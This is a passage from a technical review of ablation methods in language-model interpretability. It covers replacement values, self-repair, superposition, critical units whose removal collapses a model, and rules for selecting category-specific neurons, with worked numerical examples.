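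These error estimates are already smaller because the same questions are tested before and after the ablation. With two separate samples of 150 questions and accuracy near 60%, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be 5.7 points.

Having few tasks makes the results uncertain, and adding more questions would not remove that uncertainty. Han and colleagues, who had only nine tasks per domain, test whether their results could be due to chance by shuffling the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times and checking how often the shuffled labels give a difference at least as large as the real one. The drop within the domain was 3.9 times the drop elsewhere for physical reasoning, which was significant ($p = 0.021$), and 4.0 times for social reasoning, which was not ($p = 0.074$).

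The random control is also noisy, so a single random draw is an unreliable baseline, at least for large sets of neurons. In the vision model that Pochinkov and colleagues tested, accuracy varied by up to 5.4 points across three random selections of half the attention neurons, more than it differed between zero ablation, mean ablation and their own method.

A different error arises when researchers choose components and test them on the same examples. Some components will seem to matter for a category because of chance patterns in those examples, which inflate only the diagonal of the matrix. Zhao and colleagues split their questions in half to prevent this, and Li and Subramani selected components on 1,000 examples per task and tested them on a separate 200.

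### How the replacement value changes the result

Every entry in the matrix also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Han and colleagues ablated the same neurons of Qwen2.5-32B in three ways. Each cell below shows two drops in percentage points, first in the neurons' own domain and then in other domains.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
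| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In every case, the drop is larger within the domain than outside it, but how much larger depends on the ablation method. Counterfactual ablation did two to eight times as much damage within the domain as the other methods. For language neurons, it gave a ratio of 49, compared with 10 for mean ablation and 12 for zero ablation.

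Han and colleagues expected the larger damage, because their counterfactual values come from a question with a different answer and so push the model towards a wrong one. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Han and colleagues' rule for selecting neurons probably adds to the effect, because it estimates the damage from this same kind of replacement. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two questions by the output's sensitivity to that neuron.

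Counterfactual ablation can also miss components the model needs, because it removes only what differs between the two inputs. One pair used in these experiments is "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". A neuron that signals that a verb should come next would presumably be about equally active on both, so swapping its activation would have almost no effect. The selection rule would then score it near zero, even if the model could not produce a sentence without it. Low spillover in such experiments shows that the neurons that distinguish the answers are fairly specific, but it is little evidence about components that both inputs need.

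Zero ablation does remove that shared machinery, but it can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention neurons have activations centred near zero, but a minority do not. Some of these have activations that cluster around two values, neither of them zero. Such a neuron may rarely take the value zero, and it may rarely take its mean value either, because the mean can fall between the two peaks.

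Peak ablation sorts a neuron's activations on a dataset into narrow bins and replaces the activation with the midpoint of the bin that holds the most activations. With half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B ablated at random, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation. Replacing the activations with ones taken from machine-generated text lowered it to 17.9%. The same neurons were ablated each time, but the drop in accuracy ranged from about 9 to 42 points depending on what replaced their activations.

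Peak ablation did the least damage in both next-token prediction models. In the vision model, its effect was indistinguishable from that of mean or zero ablation, and in RoBERTa, with 90% of the neurons removed, it left accuracy lower than either of them did. The experiments ablated random neurons and measured pooled performance, so they don't show whether peak ablation gives a better measure of specificity.

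Li and Janson's search for the least harmful constant, which they call optimal ablation, takes the idea further. If $M$ is the full model and $M_a$ is the model with one component fixed at the value $a$, the replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the ablated model relative to the full model's predictions, averaged over inputs $x$ from the task. In practice, they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

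Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. A random replacement that ignores the input can't do less damage on average, because its expected damage is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Resample ablation, which takes the activation from another randomly chosen input, is one such replacement. For the median component in a GPT-2 test, optimal ablation did 17.7% as much damage as resample ablation. Optimal ablation may still leave some spoofing, since every possible constant might give later components false information.

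In the same test, optimal ablation ranked components much as counterfactual ablation did (rank correlation 0.91), while zero ablation's ranking matched less closely (0.59). Counterfactual ablation also did only slightly more damage than the optimal constant, unlike in Han and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Li and Janson's partner sentences contained random new names, which remove the right answer without pointing to the particular wrong answer available.

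The best constant to replace a component's activation with depends on the inputs, as does the component's mean activation. This complicates measurements of specificity, though studies of single tasks can ignore it. If researchers replace a neuron's activation with its average over French text, for example, the replacement may still signal that the text is French, so they could miss a neuron whose only function is to signal the language. Averaging over many categories avoids this but may produce a value that is unusual for each of them. Researchers filling in an ablation matrix should at least use the same reference data for the chosen sets and the controls.

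### Shifting neurons instead of removing them

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a case in which ablating neurons had almost no effect, even though those neurons could clearly control the output. They studied how the language model multilingual BERT represents grammatical attributes such as gender and tense. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a word after a given layer, so they are dimensions of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP block.

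In one experiment, they ranked the coordinates by how much their average values differ between masculine and feminine Spanish words. They then either set the top 50 to zero or shifted them towards the average for the other gender:

$$h_n \leftarrow h_n + \alpha_n\left(\bar{h}_n^{\,\text{other}} - \bar{h}_n^{\,\text{own}}\right)$$

Here $h_n$ is the value of coordinate $n$, and the two barred terms are its averages for words of the other gender and of the word's own gender. The multiplier $\alpha_n$ is largest for the top-ranked coordinates.

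They separately counted errors of the intended kind, which keep the right dictionary word and change only the attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made" in a test of tense. With the shift in layer 2, the model got 49% of its predictions wrong. Errors of the intended kind made up 37% of all predictions, and unintended errors made up the other 12%. With the same 50 coordinates set to zero, 1% of predictions were wrong and none showed the intended error. Counting the intended errors separately measures both impact and spillover.

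In most of the tests, zeroing about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in later layers, did not raise the error rate. Zeroing 600 to 700 caused many errors, but the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation. As more coordinates were zeroed, ablation went from having no effect to disrupting the model's output generally, without a specific effect in between.

The model's task explains some of this. The researchers did not hide any words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it had been given, and the information it needed was probably present many times over. The shift was also large, moving the top coordinate by eight times the difference between the two averages. The result shows that these coordinates can control gender in the output, but not that the model depends on them, which is what ablation tests.

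Antverg and Belinkov also warn against judging a ranking of neurons by how well a classifier can read an attribute from the top few. In some tests, one classifier did better with its worst-ranked neurons than another did with its best-ranked ones, so the score reflected the classifier more than the ranking. One ranking was the best for reading attributes from small sets of neurons but usually the worst for changing them. For English tense in layer 2, changing 150 neurons chosen by that ranking produced the intended error in 26% of predictions, while changing 30 chosen by the simple ranking by differences in averages produced it in 38%.

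### What a specific effect does not prove

Even a large, well-controlled specific effect doesn't establish what the components do. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when brain damage removes one ability and leaves another intact, because the lost ability may just have been harder. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs the first ability but not the second, and damage to another area does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns. In an ablation matrix, a double dissociation appears as two categories with large drops on the diagonal and small drops in the two off-diagonal entries that pair them.

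In a free-text example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. It wrote grammatically but drew wrong conclusions when they instead set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero. The matrix of 46 tasks is much stronger evidence for this pattern than this single example.

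A double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has two separate parts. Suppose every neuron in a network contributes to two tasks, in proportions that vary smoothly from mostly one to mostly the other. Removing the neurons at each end in turn would produce a double dissociation, even though no boundary divides the network into two parts.

The categories may also differ in ways other than the ability researchers mean to test. Zhao and colleagues asked all their questions in English so that the effect of ablating a culture's neurons would not simply be damage to the model's handling of that culture's language. In Han and colleagues' tasks, questions about physics mention objects and materials, while questions about social life mention people and feelings, so Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain which tasks share neurons. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons matched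 the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while the best grouping by wording scored 0.39. Wording therefore probably explains only part of the pattern.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari game console. They worked with a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors and is accurate enough to run classic video games. They treated three games as the processor's behaviours and removed transistors to see which games would still run. Some removals disabled only one of the games.

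By the measures above, those transistors have a high impact on one game and no spillover to the other two. But no part of the processor is devoted to any game. The processor carries out simple, general operations, and the games exist only in the programs it runs. A transistor can be critical for one game because only that game, of the three, depends on a certain operation. Testing a few hundred more games would probably reveal others that need the same transistor.

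The comparison with neural networks is imperfect, because training on a task shapes a network's components, whereas nobody designed the processor around these games. But a neuron can look specific for the same reason. If a neuron responds to domed churches and only one culture in the test has them in its pictures, ablating the neuron will reduce performance on that culture alone. Adding a second culture with domed churches to the matrix would remove this apparent specificity.

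## Why some removals spread and others do little

How much removing a neuron affects a category of inputs depends on how active the neuron is on those inputs and how much its output changes the model's answer. Selectivity measures only the activity, which explains much of the gap between what a neuron responds to and what its removal affects. The effect also depends on other components, because some rely on the neuron and others compensate for its loss.

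### The effect of removing one neuron

A language model picks its next token from the last vector in the residual stream, $z$. It divides $z$ by a measure of its size, $\sigma$ (a step known as normalization), and takes the dot product of the result with a fixed vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit. The answer margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong one:

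$$m = \frac{(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})\cdot z}{\sigma}$$

Since $z$ is a sum, and neuron $n$ adds its activation $a_n$ times its output vector $o_n$, the neuron's own share of the margin is $a_n b_n$, where

$$b_n = \frac{(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})\cdot o_n}{\sigma}$$

The output weight $b_n$ is how far the margin rises per unit of activation. Zeroing the neuron takes its share away. Averaged over the questions in category $C$, the margin changes by roughly

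$$\Delta m_C \approx -\,\bar{a}_{n,C}\; b_{n,C}$$

This assumes that the activation and the output weight don't vary together from question to question, and that nothing else in the network reacts.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component's direct effect as its share of the right answer's logit. Many neurons have no direct effect. For example, a neuron that fires on "Bulgaria" in the middle of a question adds its output to that token's stream, and only attention heads can carry the consequences to the last token. To include such indirect routes, researchers can replace $b_n$ with the slope of the whole margin with respect to the neuron's activation. The estimate is still first-order, because it assumes the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero.

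In this invented example, the answer margin is 1.0 on both category A and category B.

| | Mean activation on A | Mean activation on B | Output weight | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective neuron | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Shared neuron | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The selective neuron is twenty times as active on A as on B. Removing it lowers the margin to 0.6 on A and 0.98 on B, so neither answer changes. The shared neuron is only slightly more active on A than on B, but removing it lowers the margins to −2.0 on A and −1.4 on B, which makes both answers wrong. This neuron's contribution can exceed the whole margin because other components lower the margin. Removing four neurons like the selective one lowers the margin by 1.6 on A and 0.08 on B, which changes only the answer on A.

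Mean ablation removes only the difference between a neuron's activation and its average over the reference data. If the reference data contain equal amounts of A and B, the shared neuron's average is 1.35, and mean ablation lowers the margin on A by 0.3. Zero ablation lowers it by 3.0, mostly by removing activity common to both categories.

### What each ranking favours

Ranking neurons by their effect on A puts the shared neuron first. A large output weight multiplies a neuron's effect on every category where it is active, so the highest-ranked neurons tend to be ones that matter for every category. In this example, subtracting the effect on B still leaves the shared neuron first, with 0.6 against 0.38 for the selective neuron. Dividing the effect on A by the effect on B puts the selective neuron first, with 20 against 1.25.

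Ranking by selectivity has the opposite fault, because it ignores how strongly a neuron affects the output. On the index that Morcos and colleagues used, the selective neuron scores 0.90 and the shared one 0.11. But a neuron with mean activations of 0.02 on A and 0.001 on B would also score 0.90, and it would take 250 such neurons, each with the same output weight of 0.2, to remove a margin of 1.0. A neuron that fired only three times in the sample, each time on A, would score 1, the maximum. Lists of selective neurons therefore tend to include many weak ones, which fits the 2018 finding that many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed.

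Pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller, gives indirect evidence that activity and output weight both matter. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored each weight by its magnitude times the size of the activation it multiplies, then removed the lowest-scoring weights. This worked much better than scoring by magnitude alone. They judged the pruned models on general performance, so the result is evidence about the overall effect of removing weights, not about specificity.

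Specificity can also come from the output weight. A neuron might be equally active on geography and arithmetic questions but raise only the logits of place names. It would have no selectivity, but its direct effect would be limited to geography questions. This is less likely in multiple-choice tests because the answers are the same few letters in every category.

Specificity also tends to fall as researchers remove more neurons from a list. Later entries are usually less selective, so each adds more spillover for the same impact. Accuracy on the target eventually stops falling, while the spillover keeps growing. Removing three neurons like the selective one is enough to make the answer on A wrong, and removing more can't lower accuracy there any further. But each neuron removed still takes 0.02 from the margin on B, and removing fifty would reduce that margin to zero. This may help explain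 why the ratio of drops fell as Han and colleagues enlarged their sets.

Questions within a category have different margins, and those with the narrowest margins fail first. If most of a category's margins are narrow, it will lose accuracy under almost any ablation, so it can be fragile without depending on any particular neuron.

### Features that share neurons

A neuron can affect several categories because it takes part in several features. Under superposition, a layer's activations are

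$$h = \sum_i x_i d_i$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. A later component can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $d_j$:

$$d_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The sum on the right is the interference term, which shrinks as the directions get closer to perpendicular.

Zeroing neuron $n$ removes one coordinate from every direction at the same time. The reading of feature $j$ then changes by

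$$-\,x_j\, d_{j,n}^2 \;-\; d_{j,n} \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\, d_{i,n}$$

The first term is a loss of the feature's own signal, and the second is a change in the interference from other features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* includes the case, mentioned earlier, of two neurons that represent five features. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and the one at 0 degrees lies along the first neuron. Zeroing that neuron removes all of the signal of the feature at 0 degrees, 65% of the signal of the features at 144 and 216 degrees, and 10% of the signal of the other two.

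The ablation also changes the interference between features. Afterward, the reading for the feature at 144 degrees is 0.35 when that feature is present at full strength, but 0.56 when only the feature at 72 degrees is present. Later components would therefore confuse the two features. This kind of damage can affect categories that seem to have little to do with the neuron.

By the same arithmetic, removing one neuron from a larger layer can have a very weak effect. The squares of a unit-length direction's coordinates sum to 1, so if a feature is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, removing one of them reduces the feature's signal by 0.1%.

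### Machinery that every task uses

A neuron may also have only one function, but one that every task requires. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) identified neurons that probably fit this description in four language models. They asked each model whether factual statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron's output vector raises the logits of "true" and "yes" and lowers that of "false".

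They applied counterfactual ablation to this neuron, using a matching statement with the opposite answer. The margin, summed over true and false statements, fell from 7.78 to 3.67, a drop of 53%. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, two neurons together accounted for 54% to 57% of the margin. Such a neuron would probably have a high impact on true-or-false tests of a model's knowledge of both France and Egypt, although it has no particular connection with either country.

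How far the effects of a removal spread also depends on the component's position in the network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. The early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, but ablating them had large effects, presumably because the later layers depend on their output.

When damage spreads through superposition, because a neuron mixes unrelated features, researchers may be able to separate those features by removing a direction, or only part of the neuron's range. This doesn't work when damage spreads through shared machinery, because the neuron has only one function and every task needs it.

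### A few units that can disable a whole model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for very small sets of units whose removal would wreck a language model. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed units from the top of the list down until perplexity on one 30-token passage rose tenfold.

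They found such a set in each of the 21 models they tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These are four of their results, measured on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

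The abstract reports an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72B model, but the results report that figure for Gemma-7B. Qwen2.5-32B is the weakest case.

A model that guessed evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B had a far higher perplexity, so it was confidently predicting wrong tokens. It answered "What is the capital of France?" with a string of backslashes. It and two other models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks in fields from science to coding. Some were multiple-choice tests, where guessing would earn a few points, so the zeros reflect a loss of coherent output more than a loss of knowledge in each field.

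Most of these units, which Qin and colleagues call neurons, don't seem to be neurons in the sense used here. They are mainly in the output of an MLP block's last matrix, which holds the neurons' output vectors. Each appears to be one coordinate of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream, so zeroing it removes what all the block's neurons contribute to that coordinate. The paper also reports over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, while Li and Subramani's counts for smaller models suggest only a few million for a model of this size. Qin and colleagues don't explain the difference.

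Qin and colleagues also zeroed units on the input side of the MLP blocks, whose values determine the activations of ordinary neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the ten highest-ranked units raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, and zeroing 1,000 raised it to 307. A fourfold rise from ten units is a large overall effect, although they describe the damage as mild and it is tiny next to the collapse. Zeroing ten random units barely changed perplexity. Zeroing 1,000 random units raised it to 113 on average, with a standard deviation of 191 across 100 draws, which suggests that a few draws included very important units.

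### Massive activations and super weights

The critical units resemble the massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. These are a handful of values that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly the same whatever the text, so they act as constants built into the model. Attention heads also concentrate their attention weights on the tokens where these activations occur.

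In the first-order formula, a component with a constant activation has the same first factor for every category. It is not selective, and removing it can harm everything that depends on it. Because a constant carries no information about the input, zeroing it would do harm only through what Li and Janson call spoofing. Replacing it with its average at the same token position should change very little. An average over all positions would not work as well, because the value is massive at only a few of them.

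Some of Qin and colleagues' results fit this account. They found the same units in a model whichever text they used, in five languages, as long as the text had more than about ten tokens. Zeroing the units found in one version of a model also wrecked related versions with different training. But ranking units by activation size did not reveal the critical sets, even when the researchers zeroed 1,000 units. They argue that the units are not outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That test rules out rounding errors, but it doesn't show that the activations are of ordinary size, so the link to massive activations is plausible but unproven.

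*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to the normalization and MLP weights of one layer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that one coordinate of the input to a single MLP block controls these activations, which appear when that coordinate is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

The formula for gated neurons shows why the output can grow so quickly. When the input to SiLU is large and positive, SiLU returns nearly the same number. If coordinate $c$ dominates the input $h$, neuron $n$ then has an activation of about

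$$a_n \approx g_{n,c}\, u_{n,c}\, h_c^2$$

so doubling the coordinate quadruples the activation. Mao and colleagues find that a few columns of the block's last matrix, which are the output vectors of a few neurons, give massive activations their shape.

Qin and colleagues also cite earlier work on "super weights", single parameters in these same matrices whose removal can badly damage a model. Each parameter in such a matrix is one entry in one neuron's output vector, so its contribution is that entry times the neuron's activation. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) measures the activations that super weights multiply in Qwen2.5-0.5B. These averaged 52 times the typical size in one early layer and 5 to 10 times in most layers. Super weights may therefore help cause massive activations, because a very active neuron with a large entry in its output vector adds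 a huge value to the stream.

It is less clear why training produces such values. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that these values push a model's representations away from the points where its nonlinear functions switch, so small changes in the input have simpler effects. In language models, they found that massive activations grew during training roughly in step with robustness to disturbed inputs. This evidence is correlational, but if they are right, removing the values might make the whole model more erratic.

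### Duplicated information and self-repair

At the other extreme, many removals have almost no effect. One reason is that networks store much of their information in more than one place, as Antverg and Belinkov's results suggested. *SparseGPT* (2023) removed at least half of the weights from very large language models, without retraining, and with little loss of accuracy. It chose the weights by solving a regression problem, so the result doesn't show that any half could be removed with as little effect.

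Ablating a component can also have little effect because later components change their output in ways that offset the loss. McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They used resample ablation, replacing a layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and most prompts, the ablation had a smaller effect than the layer's direct effect on the model's output. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers would also lose the ablated layer's output.

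"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer directly added 2 to the logit, ablating it would then lower the logit by only about 0.6, so ablation alone would understate the layer's direct effect.

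Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads, using ordinary text and several families of models. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. They found it in many later layers, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

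Some of the repair came from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, one neuron among the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied with the text, however. In a smaller model, no single neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

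Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons don't react to damage at all, because they were already opposing the signal in the intact model. To test this, they changed the signal from their true-or-false neurons by degrees instead of removing it. With $\lambda$ as the strength of the signal, they modelled the contribution of a later component $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

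Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. A negative $\gamma_r$ means the component opposes the signal. A backup that switched on only after damage would produce a bend in the line.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at held-out intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence that much apparent repair occurs because removing a signal also removes the constant opposition to it. However, the evidence comes from one task and from components chosen because their output vectors point to words about truth or falsity. Released opposition may not explain every case in which a later attention head takes over.

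If later components respond linearly, a first-order estimate can include their response. For example, if each unit of a neuron's activation directly adds 2 to the margin and causes a later neuron to subtract 1.4, the total slope is 0.6. An estimate based only on the direct effect would be more than three times too high.

Researchers once suspected that self-repair came from dropout, because switching off random parts during training would encourage a model to develop backups. But Chinchilla 7B self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components may refine a shared guess at the next token, with later ones doing whatever earlier ones left undone. They present this as speculative and note that some kinds of attention head don't seem to have backups.

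### Normalization

Part of the repair involves no other component. Removing a head usually makes the final vector smaller, and the model then divides it by a smaller number, which enlarges what remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose that the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit gains 0.30 from the rescaling and loses 0.51 with the head, so it falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

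Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the normalization divisor on all the tokens where the head mattered most, and resample ablation shrank it on 91% of them. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they studied to normalization. The two papers' figures are hard to compare because reversing a neuron's signal does not necessarily make the final vector smaller.

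The last normalization step enlarges all the logits by the same factor, so it can make an ablation look weaker in measurements of logits, but it doesn't change which answer has the highest logit. Normalization inside earlier layers can change the answer, because later components process the rescaled values nonlinearly.

### Why a group can matter more than its members

Removing several components together often has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. This can happen when the effect is measured by accuracy, even if the effects on the margin are additive. In the example above, removing one selective neuron changes no answers, but removing three together makes every answer on A wrong.

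The effects on the margin may also fail to add up. If two neurons carry the same signal and a later component responds fully to either, removing one does nothing and removing both removes the response. A second-order estimate for a set of neurons $S$ includes such interactions:

$$\Delta m \approx -\sum_{n \in S} a_n b_n + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{n \in S} \sum_{k \in S} a_n a_k\, c_{nk}$$

Here $b_n$ is the total slope, and $c_{nk}$ is how much the slope for one neuron changes with the activation of the other. For duplicate neurons, $c_{nk}$ is negative because each adds less while the other is active, so removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. A set of 10 neurons has 45 pairs and a set of 1,000 has 499,500, so even small interactions can add up to a large effect.

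Qin and colleagues found a large interaction among the four critical units of Llama-3.2-1B by zeroing every combination of them. Perplexity started at 17.9. Zeroing any one unit left it below 18.5, and zeroing any three left it below 25, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.59 million. The four single effects on loss add up to about 0.09, while the joint effect was about 11.4.

The damage also depended sharply on how far the activations were reduced. In Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity was 5.5 with the seven critical units intact, 6.1 with their activations at half strength, 2,194 at 30% strength, and 3.85 million at zero. Reversing the sign of the activations raised perplexity only to 25.8, so their size seems to matter more than their sign.

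Qin and colleagues suggest that the units form a tightly linked circuit in which the remaining units can partly compensate for those removed. Normalization might also contribute if the units produce massive activations. For example, a vector might have four coordinates of size 1,000 and many small ones with a combined size of 50. After normalization, removing one, two or three of the large coordinates enlarges the small ones by factors of about 1.2, 1.4 and 2, while removing all four enlarges them by a factor of about 40. Reversing the signs of the large coordinates would not change the vector's size.

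Their own checks give this explanation little support. The collapse remained when they removed the normalization step from one layer at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, although all the other layers were still normalized in each test. They also report exactly zero change in the normalization values in every layer. That is surprising when the stream has changed so much, so this check may not have measured the relevant quantity.

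Smaller interactions also occur between ordinary neurons. In two of the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied closely, the true-or-false signal came from a pair of neurons. Slightly weakening both changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone. They attribute the excess to the fact that when only one neuron was weakened, the other still carried part of the signal.

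These interactions limit what researchers can learn by removing neurons one at a time. A ranking based on single ablations will place duplicated components low, even if a category depends on them as a group. Ahmad and colleagues describe concurrent work that ablates the main components first, then looks for others whose removal now matters more. Single ablations can also miss spillover. Removing any one neuron in a set may not harm other categories, but removing the whole set may eliminate both a function they need and its backup.

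## Selecting neurons by category in vision-language and audio models

The damage from removing a neuron depends on both its activity and its output weight, but most studies of vision-language and audio models select neurons by activity alone. In most of these models, an encoder turns an image or a recording into vectors, and a language model processes those vectors together with the text tokens. Researchers record how often each neuron in the language model fires on inputs from each category, rank the neurons with a formula, and ablate the top-ranked ones. Even in the same model and on the same questions, the choice of formula can determine whether the effect of ablation is fairly specific or not specific.

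### Four rules based on firing rates

Zhao and colleagues compared four rules for selecting neurons in their study of cultures. Their questions come from CVQA, a test that tags every question with a country and language, such as "Ireland–Irish". They pooled the Indian tags, the Indonesian tags and the Spanish-language tags into one group each, which reduced 39 tags to 25 groups. To choose neurons, they recorded activity only on questions the intact model answered correctly.

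All three of their models use gated neurons, and they count a neuron as firing on a token if its SiLU factor is above zero. The firing rate of neuron $n$ on culture $c$ is then

$$P_n^{(c)} = \frac{\text{tokens from culture } c \text{ on which neuron } n \text{ fires}}{\text{all tokens from culture } c}$$

The tokens include those that represent the image as well as those of the question.

The simplest rule, LAP (activation probability), ranks neurons by this rate alone:

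$$\mathrm{LAP}_n^{(c)} = P_n^{(c)}$$

LAPE (activation probability entropy) measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread over the cultures. It rescales the neuron's rates so that they sum to 1, then takes their entropy:

$$\mathrm{LAPE}_n = -\sum_c \tilde{P}_n^{(c)} \log \tilde{P}_n^{(c)}, \qquad \tilde{P}_n^{(c)} = \frac{P_n^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} P_n^{(c')}}$$

The entropy is 0 if the neuron fires for only one culture and about 3.2 (the natural logarithm of 25) if it fires equally often for all 25, so low entropy means high selectivity. Zhao and colleagues discarded the less active neurons and pooled the lowest-entropy neurons from the rest. Because entropy doesn't indicate which culture a neuron is selective for, they then chose the neurons in the pool that fired most often on each culture.

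MAD (mean activation difference) compares a neuron's rate on one culture with its average rate $\bar{P}_n$ over all of them:

$$\mathrm{MAD}_n^{(c)} = \left| P_n^{(c)} - \bar{P}_n \right|$$

ConAct (contrastive activation margin), which Zhao and colleagues introduced, is the gap between a neuron's highest rate and its second highest:

$$\mathrm{ConAct}_n^{(c)} = P_n^{(1)} - P_n^{(2)}$$

A neuron gets this score only for the culture with its highest rate and isn't eligible for any other.

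This invented example has four cultures, and the aim is to find neurons for culture A.

| Neuron | Firing rates on A, B, C, D | LAP | Entropy | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 0.95, 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Active on A and B | 0.40, 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Mostly active on A | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
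| Mostly inactive on A | 0.05, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.23 | not eligible |
| Almost silent | 0.02, 0, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

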